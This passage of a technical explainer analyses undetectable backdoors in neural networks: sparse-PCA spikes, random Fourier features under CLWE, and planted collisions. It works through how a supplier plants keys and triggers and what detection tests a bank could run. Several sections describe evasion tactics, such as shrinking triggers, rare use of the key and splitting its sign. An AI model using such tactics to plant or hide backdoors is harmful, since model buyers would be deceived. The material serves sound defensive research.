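In a clean network, each ⟨gᵢ, z⟩/‖z‖ is a Gaussian with variance 1. Its square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the average of m squares has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/m). This holds for any input chosen without looking at the weights, as inputs in ordinary applications should be.

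In the backdoored network, the variance along a direction u of length 1 is 1 + θ⟨u, s⟩². An ordinary application with its values spread over 10,000 coordinates has a ⟨u, s⟩² of around 0.0001, so T is again close to 1. The trigger is different because it contains s. If x has length 1 and is perpendicular to s, then x' has squared length 1 + λ² and its inner product with s is λ. The expected value of T is therefore

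1 + θλ²/(1 + λ²).

For θ = 1, λ = 2 and m = 1,000, the backdoored network gives a T of about 1.8 on the trigger, while a clean network gives 1 ± 0.045, a difference of about 18 standard deviations. If the bank flags every input with T above 1.3, it will wrongly flag fewer than one in 100 million ordinary applications and miss fewer than one in 100 million triggers of this strength.

White-box undetectability doesn't imply that a backdoor stays hidden when its trigger arrives. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient inspector can reliably tell the backdoored network from a clean one, but anyone with the network and a single trigger can recognise the trigger by averaging a thousand squares.

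Checking a direction is easy, but the inspector had to find s among all the possible directions. The trigger supplies a direction close enough to s to check. With λ = 2, the angle between x' and s is only about 27 degrees. The best known efficient inspectors need θ to be about k/√m, while a bank with a trigger needs only a few times 1/√m, provided λ isn't small, so the bank can detect a spike roughly k times weaker.

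### The length of the trigger

The bank may not even need the weights to detect a trigger. If all genuine applications have length 1 and x is perpendicular to s, a trigger with λ = 2 has length √5, or about 2.24, so the bank can catch it by measuring its length. The table gives the expected values for the same example.

| Network and input | Length of input | T | Average ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
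| Clean network, ordinary input | 1 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Backdoored network, ordinary input | 1 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Clean network, input x' | 2.24 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Backdoored network, input x' | 2.24 | 1.8 | 1.20 |
| Backdoored network, x' shrunk to length 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.54 |

Much of the rise in the average comes from the input's length alone. The network has no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the average. Even in a clean network, a customer could get a refused application approved by scaling it up. A bank using this network would have to require inputs of length 1.

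Snoogle can meet that requirement by shrinking the trigger. On ordinary inputs of length 1, the average is 0.40 ± 0.02, so τ has to be in this range for different customers to get different decisions. The shrunken trigger gives 0.54, which is above that range, so it is still approved. It also passes the length check, but T doesn't depend on length and is still 1.8.

Snoogle could also weaken the trigger, but that would make the backdoor unreliable. At length 1, the average ReLU output is proportional to √T, so the backdoor works by raising the same quantity that the bank measures. Raising the average by one of its standard deviations raises T by about two of T's standard deviations, whatever the number of units. A trigger strong enough to overturn nearly every refusal will therefore stand out clearly in T.

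Even a bank that can only query the network can rescale an application and find the length at which the decision changes from refusal to approval. This length is nearly the same for ordinary applications, within about 5%. For the trigger in the example, it is about three-quarters of the usual length.

### From one trigger to the key

Once the bank has flagged a trigger, it may be able to recover the key. If it also has the original application, it can subtract that from the triggered one to get λs, as in the random Fourier features backdoor. Otherwise, it can use the fact that s is sparse. In the example with 10,000 coordinates and k = 100, a typical coordinate of an ordinary application is around 0.01, while the trigger adds ±0.2 to each of 100 coordinates. The bank could find the nonzero coordinates of s, and their signs, from the 100 coordinates of x' that are largest in absolute value.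 This would be harder if genuine applications had a few very large values.

The bank can then check whether Snoogle tampered with the model, which it could not do on delivery. It projects the weight vectors onto its estimate of s and finds a variance near 2, where a clean network would give 1 ± 0.045. A single trigger is enough to expose the tampering, and the bank can remove the s component from every later input. Making s sparse does not prevent either step. Triggers for the signature backdoor, by contrast, never reveal the signing key.

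### Sparse spikes in pre-trained classifiers

A random ReLU network with one fitted number is a poor classifier, and two papers from May 2026 try to hide similar spikes in networks that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from a trained image classifier. They leave the layers that extract features from the image unchanged and alter the fully connected layers that turn those features into a decision. They add a random multiple of a secret sparse direction to some of the weight vectors in these fully connected layers, along with Gaussian noise to mask it. The trigger is a faint pattern added to the image that pushes its features along the secret direction.

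A trained network's weights don't follow a known distribution, so it is unclear what a clean model should look like. Choudhary and colleagues use the original model plus the masking noise, without the sparse spikes, as their clean reference. They prove that if sparse PCA is hard, an efficient detector's advantage in telling the backdoored model from this reference tends to zero. They argue that the reference counts as clean because, under certain conditions on the model and the noise, it makes essentially the same decisions as the original. In their experiments, it agreed with the original on 97% to nearly 100% of test images.

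Eggen and colleagues object that this reference isn't a naturally occurring set of weights. This matters in practice because, if honest suppliers don't add Gaussian noise to finished models, the bank could refuse any model that appears to contain it. The bank would also refuse the noisy reference, but would lose nothing by doing so.

A larger problem is that the tested models lie far outside the theorem's range. The proof requires θ/k to be small compared with √(log d / c), where c is the number of altered weight vectors. For the vision transformer with ten classes, that expression is about 0.8, but the tested values of θ/k ranged from 337 to 660, and across all the networks they ranged from 128 to 1,164. Choudhary and colleagues note that the ratio does not rise with layer width, which they consider compatible with a theorem about growing widths, but this does not extend the guarantee to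 the tested models.

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the delivered ones. For the tested spikes, a calculation from the published parameters shows that about 94% of the squared length of the difference should lie along the secret direction, even at the weakest setting for the transformer. Ordinary PCA should find that direction without any trigger. The theorem is supposed to cover this defender, because its proof treats the original weights as known.

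The backdoor also made a ResNet-18 less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 classified 86.8% of them correctly without the backdoor, as did the noisy reference, but only 78.3% with it. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 85.2%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could notice these drops. The transformer lost less than 1.5 percentage points on every dataset.

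The backdoor usually worked. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen class in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases on CIFAR-10, but in only 60.8% for ResNet-18 on traffic signs. Choudhary and colleagues tested three detectors that inspect a model by trying to reconstruct a possible trigger. They scored each detector by the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models it flagged and the share of reference models it flagged. The mean difference was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, which averages to 0.12.

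These scores are no better than guessing. Each comparison used ten models of each kind, and because the score ignores the sign of the difference, a detector that flipped a coin for each model would average about 0.18. None of the detectors received a triggered image. The threat model assumes that the defender doesn't know the trigger, so the results apply only to inspecting the model.

### Whether the variance test carries over

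Nobody appears to have tried the variance test on these models. In principle, a defender with the original weights could subtract them from the model's weights, project the difference onto the features of a live image, and divide by the variance of the masking noise and the squared length of the features. The result would average about 1 for the noisy reference and 1 + θc² for the backdoored model, where c is the cosine of the angle between the features and the secret direction.

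At the tested strengths, this test wouldn't need a trigger. For the transformer, Choudhary and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.11 to 0.18 between clean images and the secret direction. With θ above 6,000, a typical clean image would give a value of about 80 or more.

For the theorem to cover a transformer, θ would have to be well below 15. At θ = 5, a clean image with a cosine of 0.15 would give about 1.1, which would be hidden by the random error of about 0.45 from ten weight vectors. A trigger with a cosine of 0.7 would give about 3.5 and stand out. But the published alignment figures are for clean images only, so we don't know the real value for triggers. We also don't know whether the backdoor would still work with such a small spike.

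Most buyers won't have the original weights, so they would have to compare a live image's effect on the layer with the effects of past images. The structure the network learned in training could hide the backdoor's signal in that comparison. This method is closer to the activation-based detectors that researchers have tried on ordinary trained backdoors.

### Spikes along a direction the network already uses

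Eggen and colleagues use a direction the network already has instead of adding a new one. A classifier that can tell ships from trucks, for example, must have an internal direction that separates them. They estimate this direction from the activations, keep only its largest coordinates, and amplify the weights along it. They then compute a faint image pattern that pushes a ship's activations towards the truck side.

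They conjecture that no practical test can tell the amplified direction in these trained networks from one strengthened during ordinary training, but they prove no undetectability theorem. The sparse PCA argument does not apply because the direction isn't random, and they accept that a capable defender could estimate it.

There is some reason to think that a backdoor direction is harder to detect in a trained network than in a random one. Unusually large variance along one direction is suspicious in a random network, but trained networks have several such directions as a result of learning. Sparse PCA algorithms can also fail when the background isn't plain noise. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* constructs a case in which covariance thresholding returns a direction perpendicular to the true one at least half the time. This shows that particular algorithms can fail,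 which is much weaker than a proof that all efficient ones do.

Eggen and colleagues tested ResNet18 and a vision transformer on four image datasets, with 16 combinations of model and classes. The backdoored models assigned triggered images to the chosen class between 85% and 100% of the time, but the same images often fooled the clean model too. When automobile images were altered to make the transformer classify them as trucks, the clean model did so 91% of the time and the backdoored one 95%. The trigger in this case is mostly an ordinary adversarial example, and the change to the weights adds little. For one pair of blood-cell types, however, the rate rose from 0% in the clean model to 89% in the backdoored one.

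Neural Cleanse failed to identify the backdoor in all 16 combinations. SmoothInv, which is designed to reconstruct a trigger from a clean image, often identified the wrong class. The other defences, such as pruning, fine-tuning and adding noise to the weights, are meant to remove a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues used triggered images to measure whether the backdoor still worked after these defences, but they did not test whether a detector could pick out a triggered image.

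They did compare triggered images with clean ones, using the features of a separate, pre-trained network. This measures how visible the pattern is, not what the trigger does inside the backdoored model, where it is meant to produce an unusual activation. They state that any undetectability applies to the spike in the weights, not to the trigger.

The variance test would be harder to apply to this backdoor. In the random ReLU network, ordinary inputs have almost no component along s, so a large one reveals the trigger. Here, genuine trucks already have a large component along the hidden direction, so a triggered ship might look like a truck. A defender could check whether triggered images go beyond the range of genuine trucks, since Eggen and colleagues optimise the pattern to push the activations as far along the direction as its size limits allow. They have not reported this comparison,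 so it remains untested whether this backdoor hides its triggers any better than the random ReLU network does.

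## Backdoors hidden in random Fourier features

The main white-box construction in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues uses a network whose units compute cosines. It hides the key in a periodic pattern and does not change the variance of the weights. In most practical cases the trigger reveals the backdoor, but the bank needs an ordinary input to compare it with, whereas in the sparse PCA backdoor the trigger alone reveals the hidden direction.

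### Random Fourier features

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the results and checks the sign of the total. It does badly when no flat boundary separates the approvals from the refusals. Random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007, get around this by first passing the input through m random cosine functions:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

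Each weight vector gᵢ comes from N(0, I), and each phase bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training leaves these fixed and fits only the output weights wᵢ. The classifier returns the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x).

The features measure how close two inputs are. The product 2φᵢ(x)φᵢ(y) equals cos(2π⟨gᵢ, x − y⟩) plus a second cosine that averages to zero because of the random phase. Averaging the first cosine over all Gaussian vectors gives exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²). If Φ(x) is the list of all m feature values, then

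(2/m) Φ(x)·Φ(y) ≈ exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²).

The right-hand side is called a Gaussian kernel. It is 1 for identical inputs and falls to 0.64 at a distance of 0.15, 0.17 at 0.3 and below 0.01 at 0.5. Its length scale, the distance at which it falls to about 0.37, is roughly 0.225. The kernel is never negative, which will matter for detection. The classifier can apply what it learned from one customer to another only if their applications are within a few tenths of each other, so the bank has to scale its data accordingly.

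### Continuous learning with errors

The backdoor's security depends on two lattice problems being hard. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, like the crossing points of a slanted grid in many dimensions. GapSVP is the problem of estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, and SIVP is the problem of finding a full set of short independent vectors. Hypothesis 3.7 of Goldwasser and colleagues is that polynomial-time quantum algorithms cannot solve both, even if the answers may be off by a polynomial factor.

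Cryptographers mostly use these problems through learning with errors (LWE), which Regev introduced in 2005. In LWE, a detector must distinguish random numbers from slightly noisy inner products of whole-number vectors with a secret vector, and it sees only the remainders after division by some q. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) replaces the whole-number vectors with Gaussian ones. In this version, called CLWE, the detector receives pairs (g, z) with g drawn from N(0, I). The value z is either a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 or the fractional part of ⟨g, s⟩ + e, where s is a secret vector and e is a small error.

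To create a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues keep only the pairs in which z is close to 1/2, then discard z. The inner product of each remaining g with s is close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −0.5. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to s, so researchers call them Gaussian pancakes.

The layers are hard to find because they are close together. If s has 10 coordinates and length 6.3, the layers are 0.16 apart, while the vectors spread over several units. The variance along s differs from 1 by less than one part in 10³⁰⁰, so neither PCA nor the variance test that detected the trigger in the ReLU network would find anything.

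The hardness theorem requires a secret with k coordinates to have a length of at least 2√k, because a shorter secret puts the layers further apart. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes an attack that takes about k^O(γ²) steps for a secret of length γ. At the minimum length, the exponent is proportional to k, so the attack is infeasible for large k.

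Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) then gave a direct reduction from LWE, which extends the result to classical algorithms. Learning theorists still rely on the assumption that CLWE is hard. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), for example, derives its hardness results from that assumption.

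### The lattice assumption in late 2026

In *Beyond LWE*, Fernandez (2026) describes the quantum hardness of LWE as a conjecture supported by reductions and by the study of attacks. Two recently claimed quantum algorithms challenged it. Chen withdrew the first in April 2024 after others found a bug. Simon announced the second in August 2026, and within ten days Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry showed that it could not work as described. Simon has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez finds that Simon's latest reply does not remove the obstruction.

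A more serious result came in November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Eighteen months earlier, Boudgoust's *Lattice-Based Cryptography* (2025) had listed the lack of any significant quantum speed-up among the advantages of lattices. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm takes about n^O(log n) steps when the number of structured components is fixed and their size n grows. That is slower than polynomial time, but much faster than cryptographers had thought possible.

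The attack exploits extra algebraic structure, which designers add to make encryption faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that earlier practical attacks essentially ignored this structure and treated such lattices as generic. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company as having more confidence in these lattices because of its other three papers.

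Hypothesis 3.7 concerns arbitrary lattices, and CLWE has no such algebraic structure. Nothing in 2026 therefore seems to have weakened the backdoor's assumption, although none of these assessments discusses CLWE itself.

### Theorem 6.3

Snoogle first picks k of the input's d coordinates at random, then a secret vector of length 2√k on them. This vector, with zeros everywhere else, is the backdoor key bk. It draws the weight vectors as Gaussian pancakes on the k chosen coordinates and as ordinary Gaussians on the rest. It trains the output weights honestly. To make a trigger from an input x, it computes x' = x + bk.

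For each weight vector g, the inner product ⟨g, bk⟩ equals j + 1/2 + β, where j is a whole number and β is a tiny error. The corresponding feature of the trigger is

φ(x + bk) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2πj + π + 2πβ) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b + β)) ≈ −φ(x).

The j full turns leave a cosine unchanged, and the remaining half-turn reverses its sign. Although j varies from unit to unit, every feature changes sign, and so does the weighted sum. A refusal therefore becomes an approval, or vice versa. Subtracting bk has the same effect as adding it, and adding it twice restores the original decision.

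By Theorem 6.3, the backdoor works for any data distribution and any whole number c. A trigger differs from the original input in at most d^(1/c) coordinates and lies at a distance of 2d^(1/(2c)) from it. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if Hypothesis 3.7 holds. The theorem also assumes that the weighted sum is never too close to zero on ordinary inputs, because the small errors β could otherwise stop the sign from changing.

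The proof of undetectability follows the one for the ReLU network. An efficient algorithm that could tell backdoored classifiers from clean ones by inspecting them could also tell Gaussian pancakes from ordinary Gaussians, and so could solve the lattice problems.

Choosing a larger c makes the trigger smaller but lowers the dimension of the hidden lattice problem. With d = 10,000, c = 2 gives a key with 100 nonzero coordinates and length 20, while c = 4 gives 10 nonzero coordinates and length 6.3. The other coordinates are noise and don't make the lattice problem harder. Fernandez cites a running time of about 2^(0.292n) for the usual sieving attack on a lattice of dimension n. For n = 100, that is under a billion steps, ignoring lower-order factors. A network with 10,000 inputs may therefore be too small to keep the backdoor hidden.

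### The activations at the trigger

The network has one hidden layer, so its activations are the m feature values. The phases are random, so a value of −0.4 is as likely as +0.4. Each value therefore looks ordinary on its own, and a histogram of all the values has the same shape for x' as for x. The weighted sum has the same magnitude for both inputs, so the classifier appears equally confident.

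The trigger also tolerates small changes. If the bank changes x' slightly, the features change as they would have for x, but with the opposite sign. The bit-flip test, which exposes triggers for the signature backdoor, would therefore show nothing unusual.

However, the whole list of values Φ(x') is almost exactly −Φ(x). A clean network of the size the theorem uses doesn't produce opposite lists for two inputs from a bounded region, because the kernel is never negative. But the bank can notice the reversal only if it has x, or something close to it.

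### Subtracting the original input

A bank that has an original input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get bk, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor "highly replicable". The bank can then confirm that Snoogle tampered with the model by checking that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is close to a half-integer for every unit. In a clean network, each inner product has about a one in five chance of falling within 0.1 of a half-integer, so the chance that all 1,200 do is essentially zero.

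Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### A consistency test for the trigger alone

The bank can often do without the original application. The following test is a calculation from the published definitions and does not appear in the 2022 paper. The bank takes a stored ordinary application y, such as a training example, and compares it with the live input z by computing

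C(z, y) = (2/m) Φ(z)·Φ(y).

If z is ordinary, C is close to exp(−2π²‖z − y‖²), so it is positive or near zero. This also holds in the backdoored network. If ordinary inputs gave noticeably different values there, the bank could detect the backdoor by computing C on its archive, which Theorem 6.3 rules out.

If z is a trigger x', every feature has changed sign, so C(x', y) is close to −exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²). If the original x was 0.15 away from y and the network has 1,200 features, C(x', y) is about −0.64 in the backdoored network. For a key of length 6.3, x' would be unrelated to y in a clean network, and C(x', y) would be 0 ± 0.03, about 22 standard deviations from the backdoored value.

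The test distinguishes the trigger x' from an honest application with unusual circumstances. The bank could notice without using the network that both are far from every application in its archive, but only the test separates them, giving a value near 0 for the honest outlier and −0.64 for the trigger. If the bank compared each input with a million stored applications and flagged any value below −0.3, it would wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary input in a billion.

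The test needs a reference point within roughly the kernel's length scale of x. With 1,200 features, a reference 0.35 away gives a value three standard deviations below zero, and a more distant one gives a smaller deviation. Even a million features would extend this distance only to 0.54.

If no single reference is close enough, the bank can compare x' with the average feature list of its whole archive. Suppose the kernel value between two ordinary applications averages 0.01. A typical trigger then gives about −0.01, and averaging over thousands of applications reduces the random error to 0.003.

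With a close reference, the bank can even recover the key. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x' − y⟩ differs from ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ by ⟨gᵢ, x − y⟩, which has a standard deviation of 0.15, so rounding to the nearest half-integer corrects the error in about 999 units out of 1,000. For an input with 64 coordinates, the bank then has 1,200 linear equations in 64 unknowns, which it can solve for bk after discarding the one or two equations that don't fit.

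A bank with a useful classifier will probably have such references. The classifier generalises through the kernel, so it can predict well for a new customer only if the training data contains applications somewhat similar to theirs.

### Inputs with no close reference

The hard case is an application that the bank can't predict even roughly, because its coordinates are noisy and nothing in the archive resembles it. The trigger x' = x + bk is then a very noisy copy of the key. Cryptographers study similar problems, called LWE with hints, in which an attacker receives partial information about the secret. The question is whether such a weak hint, combined with the weights, is enough to recognise a trigger.

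In one idealised case it isn't, though this is again a calculation from the definitions, not a published theorem. Suppose that on the k hidden coordinates, ordinary inputs are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 3, and that Snoogle draws the key bk from the same distribution, which makes it slightly longer than usual. Given x', the bank's best estimate of bk is x'/2. The error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 2.1 per coordinate, so bk is the sum of a known vector and an unknown one of length about 2.1√k.

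Knowing this part of the secret doesn't make the problem easier. Anyone can turn CLWE pairs (g, z) with secret s into pairs with secret s + t, for a known t, by adding ⟨g, t⟩ to z and keeping the fractional part. The unknown part is still longer than the 2√k that the hardness theorem requires. An efficient detector that gained anything from examining the weights together with the trigger would therefore solve CLWE.

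The bank could still examine the trigger by itself, since the trigger's hidden coordinates have a standard deviation of 4.2 instead of 3. This difference is harder to see when ordinary inputs are more spread out.

But the resulting classifier would be useless, because its decisions on new customers would be guesses. With k = 100, two ordinary applications would typically be more than 40 apart, and at that distance the kernel is practically zero. The network therefore could not apply anything it learned from one customer to another.

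Real data falls between these extremes. Some fields take only a few values, others are close to random, and many depend on one another. No one has proved whether a realistic distribution can allow an accurate classifier and also leave the bank without a usable reference. Goldwasser and colleagues do not analyse x' as a hint about the key, and their proof doesn't cover it. The consistency test doesn't settle the question either, because its failure on some inputs doesn't rule out a better test.

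### An implementation with 1,200 features

Collins and colleagues built the backdoor in Python with only two standard numerical libraries. Their main example has 64 input coordinates, 10 of them in the key, with 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored classifier was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

Adding the real key changed the decision on 86.9% of inputs, while adding a random key changed it on 48.9%. Under Theorem 6.3, the real key should change the decision every time. Collins and colleagues trace the shortfall to their software, which used the loosest tolerance it could and allowed ⟨g, bk⟩ to be up to 0.1 away from a half-integer. When they tightened this to 0.001, the real key changed 99.9% of decisions and the random key still changed about half. The result held at all ten combinations of sizes they tried, with the key covering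 between 8% and 50% of the coordinates.

The figure for the random key shows how large the change to the input is. Goldwasser and colleagues call their triggers close to the original because natural adversarial examples require a change of about √d, which is much larger than their triggers when d is large. But the key here has a length of 6.3, or 28 times the kernel's length scale. Moving an application that far in any direction makes the decision a coin toss, even in a clean network. A refused customer could therefore expect an approval after about two random changes of that size, while Snoogle's service works nearly every time.

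Collins and colleagues then ran six tests for differences between the backdoored model and a clean one. Three examined the weights:

- whether their overall distribution matched a Gaussian
- whether they passed a second, separate test of normality
- whether any direction had more variance than chance would produce.

The other three compared the models' raw scores, the share of inputs they assigned to each class and the spread of their confidence. None found a significant difference, and the same was true under the stricter setting.

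This is weak evidence of undetectability. As a check, Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on two independently drawn clean models. They reasoned that a test with enough power should detect some difference even between these models, but none of the tests did. The tests on the weights also look for features, such as unusual variance, that Gaussian pancakes are designed not to have.

The sizes are also small. Collins and colleagues warn that they chose them for convenience and that no one has shown these values to be cryptographically hard. With only 10 hidden coordinates, a lattice attack might well find the key.

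They did not give any of the tests a trigger. On their network, when the bank has a reference 0.15 away from the original, the consistency test should give about −0.64 under the stricter setting. The looser setting would weaken this only slightly, to about −0.60.

### Repeated triggers in a log

Collins and colleagues warn that a log of inputs could expose repeated use of the same key. A rough calculation gives the size of that risk for applications too varied for the consistency test.

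Suppose ordinary applications have 64 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, and the key is the one from the paper's example. The bank has a log of 100,000 applications, of which 1% are triggers. The key changes each of its 10 coordinates by about 2, so the log's average in those coordinates shifts by about 0.02. The random error in the average is only 0.003. If the bank knows what the average should be, it would see the shift without looking at the model.

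Snoogle could hide this shift by adding the key to half the applications and subtracting it from the others, since both work. But the triggers would then raise the variance along the key's direction from 1 to 1.4. With this many applications, chance alone would produce a direction with a variance of only about 1.05, so ordinary PCA would find the key. CLWE offers no protection because it hides the key in the weights, and the bank is looking only at the inputs.

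Reusing the key also weakens the idealised hiding argument. A second trigger made with the same key gives the bank another noisy copy of the key, which reduces the remaining uncertainty from 2.1 to 1.7 per coordinate. The hardness theorem requires 2, so the proof no longer applies, though this doesn't give the bank an attack.

These calculations assume that ordinary applications don't change over time. If incomes or loan sizes drift, the averages drift too, and the bank could mistake this drift for triggers, or triggers for drift. Snoogle can also stay hidden by selling its service rarely. With ten triggers among the 100,000 applications, the average would shift by 0.0002 and the variance would rise by 0.004, both far too small to notice.

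## Statistically undetectable backdoors that make distant inputs collide

All the backdoors described so far change a model's decision. The one that Bogdanov and colleagues hide lets the key holder alter an input heavily while the output stays almost the same, when it ought to change. Even an inspector with unlimited computing time can't reliably find this backdoor in the weights, and a detector that uses only activations can't identify its triggers. But a bank that can compare the trigger with the original input will expose both the trigger and the key.

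### A model that matches photos

Suppose the bank also buys a model from Snoogle for checking identity photos. The model turns each photo into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar photos get embeddings that are close together. When a customer sends a new photo, the bank compares the new embedding with that of the photo on file and accepts the customer if the two are close enough.

Two different inputs collide if the model gives them almost the same output. Snoogle's key is a secret vector z with one entry per pixel, each +1 or −1. The trigger x' = x + z has almost the same embedding as x. That match would do no harm, because a change of one brightness level per pixel is invisible. But Snoogle can also add a multiple cz. With c = 50, noise hides the photo, yet its embedding hardly changes. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that attackers could use such inputs to cause false matches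 or avoid true ones.

Colliding inputs made with the key always differ by a multiple of z, so Snoogle can't make one person's photo collide with another's. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could give more control over which inputs collide.

### Three constraints on the network

The model has the form F(x) = g(Ax), where A is a matrix with m rows and n columns, n is the number of pixels, and g stands for all the later layers. The construction needs three things:

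- The entries of A are independent draws from N(0, 1), training leaves them fixed, and m is smaller than n, so this layer compresses the input.
- The later layers are bi-Lipschitz. If two inputs to g are a distance r apart, their outputs are at least αr and at most βr apart, for fixed positive numbers α and β.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

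Compressing data with a random matrix is a standard technique. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a matrix roughly preserves the distances between points, as long as the points don't depend on the matrix.

The bi-Lipschitz condition ensures that any collision comes from A. It also excludes many common networks, because an ordinary ReLU and a later layer with fewer outputs than inputs each map some distinct inputs to the same output. The condition allows leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. A classifier that outputs ten scores usually has to compress again near the end, so the construction suits embedding models better.

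*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the inputs must be whole numbers within a bounded range. The system Av = 0 has more unknowns than equations, so anyone can solve it and get a perfect collision. If fractions were allowed, anyone could shrink the solution to fit any range. If the whole numbers could be arbitrarily large, anyone could scale the solution up until rounding no longer mattered.

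### Balancing a thousand lists at once

Each row of A is a list of n random numbers. A vector of signs splits the list into a plus group and a minus group, and its inner product with the row is the difference between the two sums. Minimizing this difference for a single list is the number partitioning problem. Snoogle's z nearly balances all m lists at once. Every entry of Az is at most κ√n in absolute value, where κ is roughly 2^(−n/m), while random signs would give entries of about √n.

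For a scan of n = 1,000,000 pixels and a matrix with m = 1,000 rows, κ is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The best known efficient algorithms reach only about √(m/n), or 0.03. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) proves that doing much better is hard if standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Those problems concern general lattices, for which the Cryptography Incident Review Group reports no new attack. Snoogle avoids the hard problem by choosing z first and then drawing each row of A as a Gaussian vector that z balances.

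### Why unlimited computation doesn't help

An inspector with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ sign vectors and find z, but couldn't tell whether Snoogle had planted it, because clean matrices contain balancing vectors too. A given sign vector balances a given row with probability about 0.8κ, so a clean matrix has 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ balancing vectors on average. In the example, with κ set to twice 2^(−n/m), that is about 10²⁰³.

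Planting slightly distorts the distribution of A. Because Snoogle starts from z, planting scales each matrix's probability in proportion to the number of balancing vectors it has. The distortion would vanish if every matrix had the same number, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little when m is much smaller than n. From this they show that the total variation distance between planted and clean matrices is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Snoogle trains the later layers honestly on whichever matrix it has, so training can't increase the distance.

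They also give a simple test that comes close to this bound. A planted row has almost no component along z, so its squared entries add up to about n − 1 on average instead of n. In the example, this lowers the expected sum of squares for the whole matrix by 1,000 out of a billion, while the sum's standard deviation is about 45,000. An inspector who flags matrices with a low sum gets an advantage of just under 0.01, and would need around 18,000 models from Snoogle before the combined shortfall reached three standard deviations.

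That advantage is small but not negligible, so strictly speaking the backdoor fails the white-box version of Definition 4.6. However, it resists inspectors with far more computing power than that definition covers.

### Theorem 7 and backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the advantage the key gives by a ratio they call backdoor strength. The numerator is the smallest output distance that an efficient attacker without the key can achieve between two different inputs. The denominator is the largest output distance between any x and x + z. A strength above 1 means that the key holder can make closer collisions than any efficient attacker without it.

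Theorem 7 covers every efficient training procedure that meets the three constraints. Each one has a backdoored version that differs only in how it draws A. The total variation distance between the two resulting models is of order √(m/n), and the strength is at least of order

2^(n/m) / (β* · √(nm)),

up to logarithmic factors in both cases. Here β* is the distortion of the later layers, the ratio of β to α. The bound on strength depends on the lattice assumption, but the bound on distance doesn't.

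The exponential term can be large enough to keep the backdoor strong even in deep networks. Thirty-two leaky ReLU layers with a constant of 0.01 could raise β* to 10⁶⁴ even if their weight matrices caused no distortion. But with a million pixels and 1,000 rows, 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹, so the strength would still exceed 10²³⁰, ignoring constants.

### A strength below one

By the same standard, the random Fourier features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues has a strength below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues note that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, meaning ones that flip the decision with a smaller change to the input. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

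Work on random networks makes this unsurprising. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that moving the input one small step in the direction that changes the output fastest is enough to reverse the output's sign. For an input with d coordinates, the step is about 1/√d of the input's norm, or 1% when d is 10,000. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks. All three papers concern random weights, so they don't directly cover a classifier whose output weights are trained.

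For the bank, a strength below 1 means that a flipped decision doesn't implicate Snoogle, since anyone could have flipped it with a smaller change to the input. The trigger in that construction is still special because one fixed shift works on every input and reverses every feature at once, which is what the consistency test measures. In the present construction, by contrast, only someone with the key could have made a collision that is close enough.

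### The activations look ordinary

Given the triggered input x + z, the first layer computes A(x + z) = Ax + Az. In exact arithmetic, Az is extremely small. If Snoogle stores the weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding makes each entry of Az about 0.00002, whereas adding a random sign vector instead of z would change each entry of the layer's output by about 1,000. The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers as for x, and the bi-Lipschitz condition limits how far the difference can grow.

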